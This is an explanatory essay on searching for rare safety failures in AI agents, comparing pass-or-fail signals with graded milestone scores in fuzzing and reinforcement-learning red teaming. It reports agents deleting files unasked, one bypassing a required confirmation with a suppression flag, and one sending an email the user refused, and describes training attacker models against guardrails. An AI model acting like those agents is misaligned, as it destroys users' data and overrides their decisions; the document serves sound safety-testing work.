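# Graded progress scores and pass-or-fail signals in the search for rare safety failures

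## What a search for rare failures does and what feedback it receives

Automated safety testing uses a program to look for inputs that make a system behave unsafely. The system may be the driving software of a simulated car, an ordinary computer program, a language model, or an agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line or an email account. Engineers who test cars and aircraft in simulation call this work safety validation or falsification, software engineers call it fuzzing, and developers of language models call it automated red teaming. The procedures are similar enough that one vocabulary can describe them all.

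The *system under test* is whatever the tester is examining. The *target failure* is the unsafe behaviour that the search tries to produce, such as a collision or a leaked password. A *test* is one input or scenario run on the system under test, together with the record of what happened. The *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether a test produced the target failure. For aircraft, it can be a simple rule that counts a failure when two planes come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. For a chatbot, it may be a second language model that reads the answer. Oracles can be hard to write. Software testers have long called this the oracle problem, which *AgentAssay* (2026) describes as the difficulty of determining the correct output for a given input. Choosing one target failure makes the problem somewhat easier because the oracle only has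 to recognise one kind of bad outcome.

Most such searches treat the system under test as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The tester sends inputs and observes the outputs. This works on large systems where mathematical proof does not, but a search that finds no failure only raises confidence that none exists, whereas a proof can establish it.

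### The running example: a deletion without asking

For example, an agent that helps with office work might have access to the user's files and a rule that it must ask before deleting anything. The target failure is that the agent deletes something without asking.

This setting is common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains that agents of this type work on the user's own machine with the user's privileges, and that the agent rather than the user decides which files to touch. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly this failure in tests of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill for the document service Coda required "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before any deletion. When the user asked the agent to delete a document, the agent judged that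 "interactive mode" did not apply to an autonomous agent, added a flag that suppresses the confirmation prompt, and deleted the document.

Outside of tests, agents have also deleted files that nobody wanted deleted. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, most commonly when users gave it full access without a sandbox. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays one developer's account, based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, of a coding agent that removed 48,218 live files after an instruction to leave the originals alone. In both cases the agent apparently mistook what it was deleting. That is a different fault from failing to ask the user a question, though a question might have given the user a chance to stop the deletion.

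The target failure in the example has three nested stages: the agent plans a deletion, calls the deletion tool on a real file, and does so without confirmation. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching each stage once it has reached the one before. A random test, meaning an ordinary request drawn without regard to earlier results, then produces the target failure with probability 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 8,000.

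| Stage | Chance once the previous stage has occurred | Expected number in 8,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans a deletion | 1 in 20 | 400 |
| It calls the deletion tool on a real file | 1 in 20 | 20 |
| It does so without confirmation | 1 in 20 | 1 |

These numbers are invented. They make the arithmetic easy to follow, and they do not describe any actual agent.

A failure this rare is perhaps a small matter for a single user, but it becomes a problem at scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual size of an evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If users' real requests had the same 1-in-8,000 chance of ending in an unconfirmed deletion, an evaluation of 1,000 requests would most likely record no failure, yet a service that handled a million such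 requests a day would make about 125 unconfirmed deletions daily. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) that looks useless after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after a million in deployment. Corso and colleagues expect failures to be rare partly because testers often validate mature systems late in development, when the easy failures are already gone.

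### One round of the search

In a search, the results of earlier tests influence the choice of later ones, unlike when a tester keeps drawing random requests. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reduces fuzzing, one form of search, to a short loop of named functions (*choose*, *mutate*, *eval*, *isInteresting*). SEFZ, the tool that Li and colleagues built for agent skills, follows much the same cycle. Here is one round applied to the running example.

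The search program picks an earlier test from its store of past inputs, which fuzzing researchers call seeds. When the search starts, these are examples written by people or machines. The program might pick the request "Clean up my project folder."

A traditional fuzzer alters the input by flipping or inserting bytes, which would make an English sentence unreadable. When the target is an agent, a language model rewrites the request instead. SEFZ has 16 rewriting methods, or mutation operators. One adds time pressure, another has the user claim authority, and another replaces the word "delete" with a vaguer phrase such as "take care of". With time pressure added, the request becomes "Clean up my project folder, I have to hand this laptop over in five minutes." Li and colleagues rule out jailbreaks and injected instructions at this step because they want failures that a well-meaning user could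 cause.

The agent receives the new request inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a deletion does no harm, and the test program records every tool call, file access and confirmation prompt in a *trace*. This is the expensive step, and it is unreliable because the same request can lead an agent to act differently each time. Li and colleagues therefore run each input three times and merge the traces, so that an action from any of the runs shows up in the result. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), which presents another fuzzer for agent skills, cites the cost and variability of agent sessions as the reason for selecting seeds carefully. Budgets are small as a result. SEFZ, for example, stops after at most 50 rounds on any one skill.

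**The oracle judges the trace.** In the running example, the oracle looks for a deletion, then for a confirmation between the user's request and that deletion. If it finds a deletion without a confirmation, the test has produced the target failure. In SEFZ this check is a mechanical search through a graph of labelled events, so the same labelled trace always gets the same verdict. However, a language model does some of the labelling and can mislabel events.

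**The search turns the result into a reward**, a number that the search program tries to increase. In the simplest design, the reward is the oracle's verdict, 1 if the target failure occurred and 0 otherwise. This is called a *binary signal*.

Before the next round, the program decides whether to store the new request as a seed, and may also change how often it uses the time-pressure rewrite. SEFZ stores a request if its reward is above the running median for the store.

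*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) distinguishes a *fuzz iteration*, one pass through the loop, from a *fuzz run*, one execution of the system under test. The distinction matters when comparing the resources that searches use, because one iteration can include several runs. Fifty rounds of SEFZ, for example, can involve up to 150 agent sessions.

The loop involves two judgements that are easy to confuse, whether a failure happened and where to look next. Fuzzers have traditionally kept them separate. The fuzzer in *ToFu* (2026), which tests the tools that language models call, keeps an input if it increases coverage, meaning that it exercises parts of the program that no earlier input reached. A separate oracle determines whether anything that happened there violated the security rules. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) compares automated research to fuzzing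 and argues for the same separation. It observes that most automated research systems use a single score both to steer the search and to certify its result.

A search with only a binary signal is a single-score system of this kind, because the oracle's verdict is its only guidance. In the running example, 7,999 of 8,000 random tests return the same 0. *Sparse feedback* is feedback that takes the same uninformative value on nearly every test. In most of the traces behind those zeros, the agent never considered deleting anything, but in about 19 it called the deletion tool on a real file and asked first. A *goal-proximity score* captures such differences with a graded number that measures how close a test came to the target failure.

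### Three kinds of searcher

What the reward changes depends on the design of the searcher.

Some searchers **keep and mutate good tests**. The reward determines which tests they keep as parents of new ones. Coverage-guided fuzzers work this way, and *FLARE* (2026) applies the same approach to systems of several cooperating language-model agents. The archive of kept tests can fill up with variants of a single trick. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search for harmful answers under a single score can repeatedly select one effective family of attacks. A common remedy is to divide the archive into cells, for example by style of attack and category of risk, and keep good tests in each cell. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, Rainbow Teaming, which draws a parent prompt at random from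 the archive, has a language model rewrite it to suit a chosen cell, and discards the result unless it differs enough from its parent.

Others **choose among mutation methods**, and the reward goes to the method that produced the test. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide a limited number of pulls among slot machines with unknown payouts. *AdversaBench* (2026) uses a very simple version. It has five ways to rewrite a prompt. Four times in five, it reuses the one that has done best so far on that category of prompt, and otherwise it picks one of the five at random. The one-in-five rate was a guess, according to the paper, and no experiment compared it with other values. *SLOPT* (2022) applies bandit methods to the fuzzing of conventional programs, where the fuzzer must choose both an operator and the position in the input at which to apply it. SEFZ combines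 a bandit with a store of good tests.

A third design **trains the model that generates the tests by reinforcement learning**, which uses trial and error to make actions that led to high reward more frequent. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the example of a car that approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second from 35 metres away while a pedestrian starts to cross. The trained model, called the solver, controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. At each time step the solver picks an action, the simulator carries it out, and the car responds. The simulator then returns how likely the action was and whether a collision has occurred. A run that ends in a collision receives a final reward of 0, and a run that reaches its time limit without one receives a large penalty. Unlikely actions also receive larger penalties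 than likely ones at each step, so the solver gets the most reward from collisions that could plausibly happen. For language models, the equivalent is to train one model to write prompts that make another model fail.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur

All of the searchers above look for examples. This is a different task from measuring a rate, and a good deal of confusion can follow from mixing up the two. Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals of safety validation. *Falsification* looks for any input that causes the failure. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing input with the highest probability of arising in real use, which is the goal of Koren and colleagues. *Failure probability estimation* asks how often failures will occur. In symbols, the last of these is

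P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

where x is an input drawn as it would arise in real use, f(x) is what then happens, and ψ is the safety rule. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the outcome breaks the rule and 0 when it does not, so it is the binary signal again. The failure probability is the average of that signal over realistic inputs. In the running example, if random tests resemble real use, it is 1 in 8,000.

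Suppose a search finds an unconfirmed deletion in its 40th round. The search program picks and rewrites requests to provoke a deletion, so its 40 tests do not represent ordinary requests, and the result does not mean that the agent fails 1 time in 40. Conversely, a developer who knows only that the failure rate is 1 in 8,000 has no trace to study and nothing to repair.

Even a large set of failures may not represent the full range. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, often the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. According to Jones and colleagues, testers who optimise for a rare behaviour may find a failure so improbable that no user would ever encounter it, or may look in the wrong place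 and miss one that users will encounter.

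## Why pass-or-fail feedback leaves a search without direction

A search that receives only the oracle's verdict has nothing to go on until one of its tests produces the target failure. In the running example, that takes a long time. A random request ends in an unconfirmed deletion with probability p = 1/8,000, so the average number of tests up to and including the first failure is 1/p, or 8,000. The chance of at least one failure in n independent tests is

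1 − (1 − p)^n.

In 50 tests, which is SEFZ's limit on rounds for one skill, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 0.6%. A tester needs about 5,500 tests for an even chance of seeing one and about 24,000 for a 95% chance. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the tester still needs 8,000 more on average, the same as at the start.

These figures describe random sampling, and a search is meant to do better. For example, a search might try ten rewrites of "Clean up my project folder." In seven, the agent only moves files around. In two, it plans a deletion and then drops the plan, and in one, it asks the user and then calls the deletion tool on a real file. A person who read the ten traces would choose to work on the last rewrite, but the search program receives a zero for all ten and has no basis for choosing among them.

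None of the searchers makes progress. With a purely binary reward, SEFZ's rule of storing only above-median requests would keep none of the ten, because all of them score 0 and so does the median. A program that also kept ties would keep all ten and pick the next parent at random. In a bandit algorithm, all the rewriting methods would be tied at zero. Testers of conventional programs face the same problem when a fault depends on a single true-or-false flag.

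Good rewriting methods can still reduce the number of tests needed to find a failure. If adding time pressure to requests makes an unconfirmed deletion ten times as likely, finding one takes 800 tests on average. But that gain comes from the person who thought of time pressure. The search program has no evidence that this method is better than the others until failures start to come in.

Information theory gives another measure of the problem. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on training language models with binary rewards, uses the entropy of a single outcome,

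H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is the average number of bits of information that one pass-or-fail result carries. It peaks at 1 bit when p is one half and drops to about 0.54 bits when p is 1 in 8. At 1 in 8,000 it is about 0.0018 bits, so it takes some 550 tests in the running example to get as much information as one toss of a fair coin. About nine tenths of even that small amount comes from the rare test that does fail.

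### The same stall in reinforcement learning

When reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the tests, there is a short proof that a run of zeros gives it nothing to learn from. The proof concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the two algorithms that dominate the training of language models by reinforcement learning, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. GRPO has the model make a group of G attempts at the same prompt and gives each attempt a reward r_i. It then computes the *group-relative advantage* of each attempt:

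A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε).

Here r̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update to the model is the sum

Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x),

where ∇ log π(y_i | x) is the change to the model's parameters that would make attempt y_i more likely in response to prompt x. Attempts with a positive advantage therefore become more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

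Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Suppose every attempt in the group receives the same reward c. The mean is then also c, so every difference r_i − r̄ is zero, and so are every advantage and the sum. With binary rewards, this happens whenever all the attempts succeed or all fail, so only a mixed group moves the model. If m of the G attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and each failure has −√(m/(G − m)), leaving out ε. Cai and colleagues limit the claim to the part of the update that depends on the reward. Other parts, such as a penalty for drifting away from the original model, can still change the model, but they are unrelated to the outcome the trainer wants.

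Cai and colleagues write about mathematics, where an all-failed group is a set of wrong answers. In a safety search, each attempt is a request to the agent, and it succeeds when the agent deletes something without asking. An all-failed group is therefore one in which the agent behaved safely every time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that all G attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)^G. For G = 8 and p = 1/8,000, that is 99.9%.

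The remaining groups, about 1 in 1,000, are mixed. A thousand groups of eight take 8,000 tests, so the trained searcher needs as many tests to find its first failure as a tester who draws requests at random. Larger groups do not change this, because a group of 64 is about eight times as likely to contain a failure but takes eight times as many tests.

Even the first failure a search finds is an unreliable basis for learning. *ReCast* (2026), which studies recommendation systems trained on rare hits, describes groups with a single success as fragile because one accidental hit determines the whole update. In a group of eight, the lone success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the other seven has about −0.38. If the successful request mentioned both a deadline and a laptop, the model becomes more likely to mention both, and it takes more successes to show which one mattered.

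The loss is visible in training runs. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that only 0.35% of answers (21 of 6,000) scored above zero under a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 62.2% under two graded rewards. Some answers that got zero under the pass-or-fail reward had met most of the grading criteria, with underlying scores as high as 0.92 out of 1. In *Momentum for Reasoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, with answers in groups of eight, and found that 24.7% of training batches gave no usable signal, including batches in which every answer was right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that as a model improves, it gets every answer right on more and more prompts, while still getting every answer wrong on the hard ones.

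*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists some of the ways trainers can handle such groups: sampling more on certain prompts, discarding groups without variation, computing advantages from the failed attempts themselves, correcting failures with known answers, and bringing in outside guidance. Discarding groups saves computation but adds no information. Resampling removed the empty batches in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, but each training step took 45% longer. That slowdown is acceptable when a quarter of the batches are empty. When 999 groups in 1,000 are empty, the trainer waits as long for a useful group as it would without resampling.

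Chen and colleagues propose breaking the tie with signals taken from the model's own probabilities, such as how much its written reasoning raises the likelihood of its answer. Attempts that are all wrong then get different rewards, so the update is almost never zero. For one of their models, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.1% under ordinary GRPO to 55.4%. However, they acknowledge that the new signal ranks attempts in an all-wrong group by something other than correctness, so the update need not move the model towards the right answer.

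A score can also give a safety search direction only if it varies with closeness to the target failure. In the crosswalk example of Koren and colleagues, penalties for unlikely actions give different rewards to runs that all end without a collision, but the differences reflect how plausible each run was, not how close the car came to the pedestrian.

### An experiment with strict and graded rewards

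*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a graded reward can get a model past this stall. The study trained language models on two tasks, once rewarding only complete success and once using a graded reward.

In one task, the model had to reproduce exactly a slightly altered film quote about life and a box of chocolates. The strict reward was 1 if the output contained the line, minus a deduction for extra text, and 0 otherwise. The graded reward used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. This reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the edit distance between the output and the line, and n is the length of the longer of the two.

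The other task, from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The strict reward was 1 for the correct answer (117) and 0 for anything else. For the graded reward, a second language model checked each solution for five steps, such as setting up a factorisation and applying the limits on x and y, and gave more credit for later steps than for earlier ones.

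Clay and colleagues also varied how often each model succeeded before training. They used the unmodified models, versions fine-tuned to produce the right output more often, and versions fine-tuned to suppress it. The table shows the success rates of the unmodified models and, for the mathematics problem, the suppressed version as well.

| Task and model | Before training | After strict reward | After graded reward |
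|---|---|---|---|
| Quote, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quote, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quote, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quote, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, suppressed version | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The gap in mathematics is large, but it comes from one problem, with 128 sampled answers per condition. The middle rows of the quote task show a similar pattern. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before, and that the limits other researchers have found in such training come from sparse rewards.

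That conclusion looks too strong, because no model that started at 0.00% ever succeeded, whichever reward it received. The models that improved with the graded reward started at 0.48% and 3.92%, or about 1 in 200 and 1 in 26. The behaviour in the running example is far rarer, at 1 in 8,000. Clay and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for the quote task, and a behaviour that rare would not appear in that many samples more than one time in four. The running example is therefore closer to the models that stayed at zero than to the ones that improved.

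Starting rates do not fully explain the results either. Qwen2-7B on the quote and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME problem began at nearly the same rate, yet under the strict reward one reached 99.9% and the other stopped at about 10%. The experiment does not identify a starting rate below which a binary reward stops working.

A graded reward can help a model improve without leading it to success. On the AIME problem, the suppressed model's average reward climbed to about 0.6 while its rate of correct answers stayed at zero. The equation describes two straight lines, which contain 67 and 51 of the allowed points. Adding these gives 118, but the correct answer is 117 because both lines pass through the origin, which should be counted only once. Clay and colleagues gave the answer 118 a reward of 0.6, and the five steps together are also worth 0.6. An average near 0.6 is therefore consistent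 with a model that had learned almost the whole solution but never wrote 117. Clay and colleagues describe this as partial learning. In a search for safety failures, a similar result would give the tester near misses but no confirmed failure.

### What carries over to safety testing

All of these studies except the one by Koren and colleagues are about training a model to perform a task. The proof about equal rewards applies fully to the search for safety failures too, because it depends only on the numbers and not on what they measure. The waiting-time calculation also applies, as long as the tests are roughly independent.

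Gains of this size are much less certain in a search for a rare failure. Clay and colleagues knew the exact quote and the full solution in advance, so they could build a graded reward around them. A tester knows what the final event would be but usually not which request leads to it. Training also covers many prompts at once. Chen and colleagues found that under ordinary GRPO, a model slowly improves on prompts it had always failed, because it learns from other prompts. A search for one target failure may have no easier prompts to learn from.

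The comparison is unfair to the binary signal in one respect. Training is supposed to produce a model that succeeds reliably, and by that standard Qwen3-1.7B's 10% under the strict reward is a failure, as Clay and colleagues describe it. But 10% is about 20 times the model's starting rate, and a tester who wants only one example of an unconfirmed deletion would be well served by a request writer that succeeded one time in ten.

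Designers of safety searches have drawn the same lesson from the proof. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes training a model to get past the safeguards of other language models. Its scorer rates each response from 0 to 1 and counts an attack as successful only if the score passes a fixed threshold. A partly compliant response and a flat refusal can both score below the threshold but receive different rewards, so the attacking model still has some variation within the group to learn from.

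### When a binary signal is enough

If the target failure is common, a search hardly needs a graded score. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that a group of 16 attempts has an 18.5% chance of containing no success when each attempt succeeds one time in ten, 2.8% at one in five, and 0.33% at three in ten. After Clay and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B to produce the quote 8% of the time, the strict reward was enough to raise the rate to 92.5%.

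A tester does not know in advance how common a failure is, and early tests that find nothing rule out less than they seem to. Cai and colleagues calculate that if 256 independent tests all find no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.16% at 95% confidence. After 256 clean tests, a tester therefore cannot tell whether the failure occurs once in 8,000 tests or once in 90. If it occurs once in 90, a few hundred more random tests would almost certainly find it.

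The speed of each test also matters. If a program runs a thousand times a second, the average wait in the running example is eight seconds, which is too short to justify designing a score. If an agent session takes one minute, the same 8,000 tests take five and a half days, or more than two weeks if each test consists of three sessions, as in SEFZ. For failures much rarer than this, testing takes too long even with fast programs.

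Another option is to keep the pass-or-fail signal and change the tasks. A *curriculum* is a sequence of tasks that starts with easier ones, so that successes are frequent enough to learn from at every stage. Yang and colleagues recommend this approach because the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps in the solution.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses hard mathematics problems, of which ordinary GRPO solves only about 35% within 16 attempts. It gives the model the opening part of a known solution and asks it to finish. The trainer can adjust the length of that opening to aim for a chosen success rate. The reward is still pass or fail, and the model gets no part of the solution in the final evaluation.

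Cai and colleagues use a teacher model instead. They first measure each problem's difficulty by having the model they are training attempt it up to 256 times. The teacher then writes worked solutions for 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what that model can solve. After fine-tuning on these solutions, they apply ordinary GRPO with binary rewards to a range of problems that includes enough solvable ones, and they repeat the cycle three times. Across five models, the number of evaluation problems that went unsolved in 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. Of the original 538, 226 became solvable, so 38 others must have gone from solved to unsolved. The average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by half a point. Since ordinary GRPO had no teacher, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the order of the problems from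 that of the worked solutions.

A tester could do something similar with the office agent by starting each test from a saved session in which the agent has already planned a deletion and is about to call the tool on a real file. Only the last stage would remain, and its chance is 1 in 20. About a third of groups of eight would then contain at least one unconfirmed deletion, compared with one group in a thousand before. Once the request writer had learned what makes the agent skip the question, the tester could move the starting point back to the planning stage and finally to an ordinary request. A deletion that depends on the saved session would count as a finding only once an ordinary request reproduced it. The mathematics results don't guarantee that what the request writer learned at the last stage would still work from these earlier starting points, since the wording that stops an agent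 from asking might also stop it from planning a deletion at all.

The binary signal also gives a searcher less to exploit. Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to game because they have fewer degrees of freedom, and that a model can learn to collect each added component of a reward without doing the task. To guard against this, Clay and colleagues raised the value of later steps, because with equal credit a model might settle for three steps and stop. They also deducted 0.3 from solutions that kept cycling through steps already credited. Even their strict reward for the quote needed the deduction for surplus text, because a model could otherwise have rambled until it produced the right words.

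## Scoring a test by the milestones it reaches

A *milestone* is an observable step that must occur before the target failure can occur. In the running example, the agent must call the deletion tool before it can delete a file without asking, so that call is a milestone. SEFZ, Li and colleagues' fuzzer for agent skills, bases its goal-proximity score on such milestones.

### From a written rule to a score

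The rules in a skill are ordinary sentences, such as "Deletes require user confirmation." SEFZ translates each rule into a forbidden path through the record of a run, which leads from a *source* to a *sink* with no *gate* between them. For the deletion rule, the source is anything the user supplied, the sink is a deletion, and the gate is a confirmation. Li and colleagues write such a goal as φ = (π_s, π_d, Π_g), where the symbols stand for the labels that mark the source, the sink and the gate.

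A language model starts the translation by filling in four slots: the restricted action, whether that action is the source or the sink, the gate, and any detail that narrows the action. For the deletion rule, these are a destructive action, sink, confirmation and deletion. Ordinary code then matches the slots to one of three templates, which cover unconfirmed actions, leaks of sensitive data, and access to passwords or keys. Every later verdict depends on the goal, so Li and colleagues used slots instead of asking the language model to write the whole goal directly. The slots confine the model's guesswork to one place that a person can inspect.

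The record of a run also needs structure before a program can search it for paths. SEFZ treats each entry in the trace as an event and connects two events if one triggered the other, passed data to it or came before it in sequence. It then labels the events, using five basic labels for those that handle user-supplied data, touch sensitive data, ask for confirmation, change something, or use credentials. Some labels follow from a tool's declared interface. For example, an HTTP DELETE request always counts as a change. Other labels depend on what passes through the event during the run. SEFZ intercepts confirmation prompts itself instead of relying on the agent's statement that it asked.

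Five labels are too few for some cases. In one run, an agent showed the user a summary of an email and asked for approval. The user refused, and the agent sent the email anyway. If SEFZ had only one label for confirmation, the refused prompt would count as a gate and the run would pass. SEFZ therefore uses separate labels for a prompt, a clear yes, an ambiguous reply and a refusal. It also separates deletions from other changes, so a harmless file write does not trigger a rule about deleting.

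The goal-proximity score for a trace τ and a goal φ is

ρ(τ, φ) = (m_s + m_d + m_v) / 3.

Here m_s is 1 if any event in the trace carries the source label, m_d is 1 if m_s is 1 and some event carries the sink label, and m_v is 1 if the trace contains the forbidden path. A forbidden path requires both a source and a sink, so the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The table shows the score for one trace of each kind from the office agent. The last column uses the invented odds of the running example.

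| Trace | m_s | m_d | m_v | Score | Expected number in 8,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session crashes before SEFZ records the user's request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| The agent sorts the files and deletes nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 7,980 |
| The agent asks, the user says yes, and the agent deletes a file | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 19 |
| The agent deletes a file without asking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

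### Why milestones save tests

Suppose a tester can observe all three stages of the running example: the plan to delete, the call to the deletion tool, and the missing confirmation. A random request leads to a plan 1 time in 20, so the search needs 20 tests on average to find one that does. It stores that request and rewrites it. Let q be the chance that a rewritten request still reaches a stage that its parent reached. A rewrite then leads to a tool call with probability q/20, which takes 20/q tests on average. The next rewrites have two stages to keep, so the final step takes 20/q². The total is

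20(1 + 1/q + 1/q²).

| Chance q of keeping each earlier stage | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 140 |
| 0.25 | 420 |
| 0.1 | 2,220 |
| 0.05 (1 in 20) | 8,420 |

Random sampling takes 8,000 tests on average. At q = 1/20, rewriting a promising request is no better than drawing a new one, so the true average is also 8,000. The formula gives a slightly higher figure because it leaves out tests that pass several stages at once. With q = 1, a search limited to 50 tests would find the failure nearly half the time, compared with 0.6% for random sampling.

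All of this gain comes from building new requests on earlier ones that reached a milestone. A tester who scored every trace by its milestones but then drew each new request at random would still need 8,000 tests.

Conventional fuzzing has a well-known case with q close to 1. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors in programs, describes how fuzzers struggle when a program compares part of its input with a fixed value such as the four bytes 0xdeadbeef. A random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. Some newer fuzzers split the comparison into four one-byte comparisons, so that every correct byte counts as progress. If the fuzzer keeps the correct bytes and changes only the next one, it needs about 4 × 256, or 1,024, guesses on average.

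Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms have made this kind of calculation rigorous. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) explains that if a search never loses its best result, the expected wait at each level is at most one divided by the chance of leaving that level. Bounds for searches that can lose progress require further conditions. *Self-adaptation in non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms on Discrete Problems with Unknown Structure* (2020) uses the term "survival probability" for the chance that a mutated candidate is at least as good as its parent, which plays the role of q. *Level-based Analysis of Genetic Algorithms and other Search Processes* (2014) bounds the time for a whole population of candidates, if the population is large enough and candidates improve often enough once a fixed share of them has reached a level.

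An experiment with a simulated robot arm supports the same conclusion. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argued that searches fail mainly because they do not retain a way to reach promising situations or do not return to them before trying something new. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of situations, restores one by loading the simulator's saved state, and takes random actions from there. The arm had to place an object on a chosen shelf and received a reward only for the finished placement. Go-Explore reliably found successful placements for all four shelves. A comparison algorithm received extra rewards for reaching new situations, including for touching the object. It never learned to grasp reliably and completed no placements in a billion simulation frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used. The two algorithms differ in more than the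 ability to return, and the extra rewards were for novelty instead of progress, but the result shows that rewarding an intermediate step was not enough by itself.

For a language-model agent, q depends on the agent's randomness as well as on the rewriting. Suppose 1 test in 20 leads to a planned deletion. It may be that 1 request in 20 makes the agent plan a deletion every time, in which case that request is worth storing. Or every request may have a 1 in 20 chance, in which case the stored request led to a planned deletion by chance, and repeating it word for word gives q = 1/20. A tester can distinguish these cases by running the stored request unchanged 20 times and counting how often the agent plans a deletion again. Restoring a saved session, as Go-Explore does with its simulator, avoids the problem because the earlier stages have already happened.

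SEFZ's tests are conversations of several turns, and each rewrite changes only one of the user's messages, which should raise q. Some rewriting methods alter only the user's answer to the agent's confirmation question, for example to "I'm not stopping you," and keep the request that led the agent to ask. Li and colleagues do not report how often their rewrites preserve earlier milestones, so we don't know which row of the table above describes SEFZ.

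Whether progress is kept matters just as much when an agent makes the repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task made up of k milestones, each with a small chance p of success per attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the task within B attempts is about B·p^k. If it keeps all its progress, the chance is about (B·p)^k/k!. Both approximations hold only while the chances remain small. In one of the paper's examples, evaluators test an agent ten times at each of four milestones and it fails every time. They can then claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts if failures erase its progress. If it keeps its progress, they can make that claim for only 10 attempts.

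These formulas assume that the milestones come in a fixed order, that no other route leads to the failure, and that the chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the measured value, whatever happened at earlier milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show what can go wrong when one hidden factor decides every step. In the running example, suppose 1 request in 20 mentions a deadline, and these requests always pass all three stages while others pass none. The target failure would then occur once in 20 tests, so a search would hardly need milestones to find it.

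### Where the score gives no direction

The milestones that SEFZ uses are coarser than the three stages in the calculation. For a rule about unconfirmed actions, the source is user input, which every working test has, so a test earns the first third of the score almost automatically. That third is harder to earn under a rule about data leaks, where the source is sensitive data that the agent has to open first.

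A plan to delete also earns nothing, because SEFZ records actions and has no label for intentions. All 7,980 tests that score 1/3 in the table form a *plateau*, a set of tests with equal scores, so the score cannot guide the search among them. About 380 of them contain a planned deletion that the agent dropped, but their scores don't distinguish them from the rest. The search can only progress when a test passes both planning and the tool call, which happens 1 time in 400. It therefore needs an average of 400 + 20/q² tests, or 420 at q = 1 and 480 at q = 0.5. Both figures are still far below 8,000, but far above the 50 rounds that SEFZ allows.

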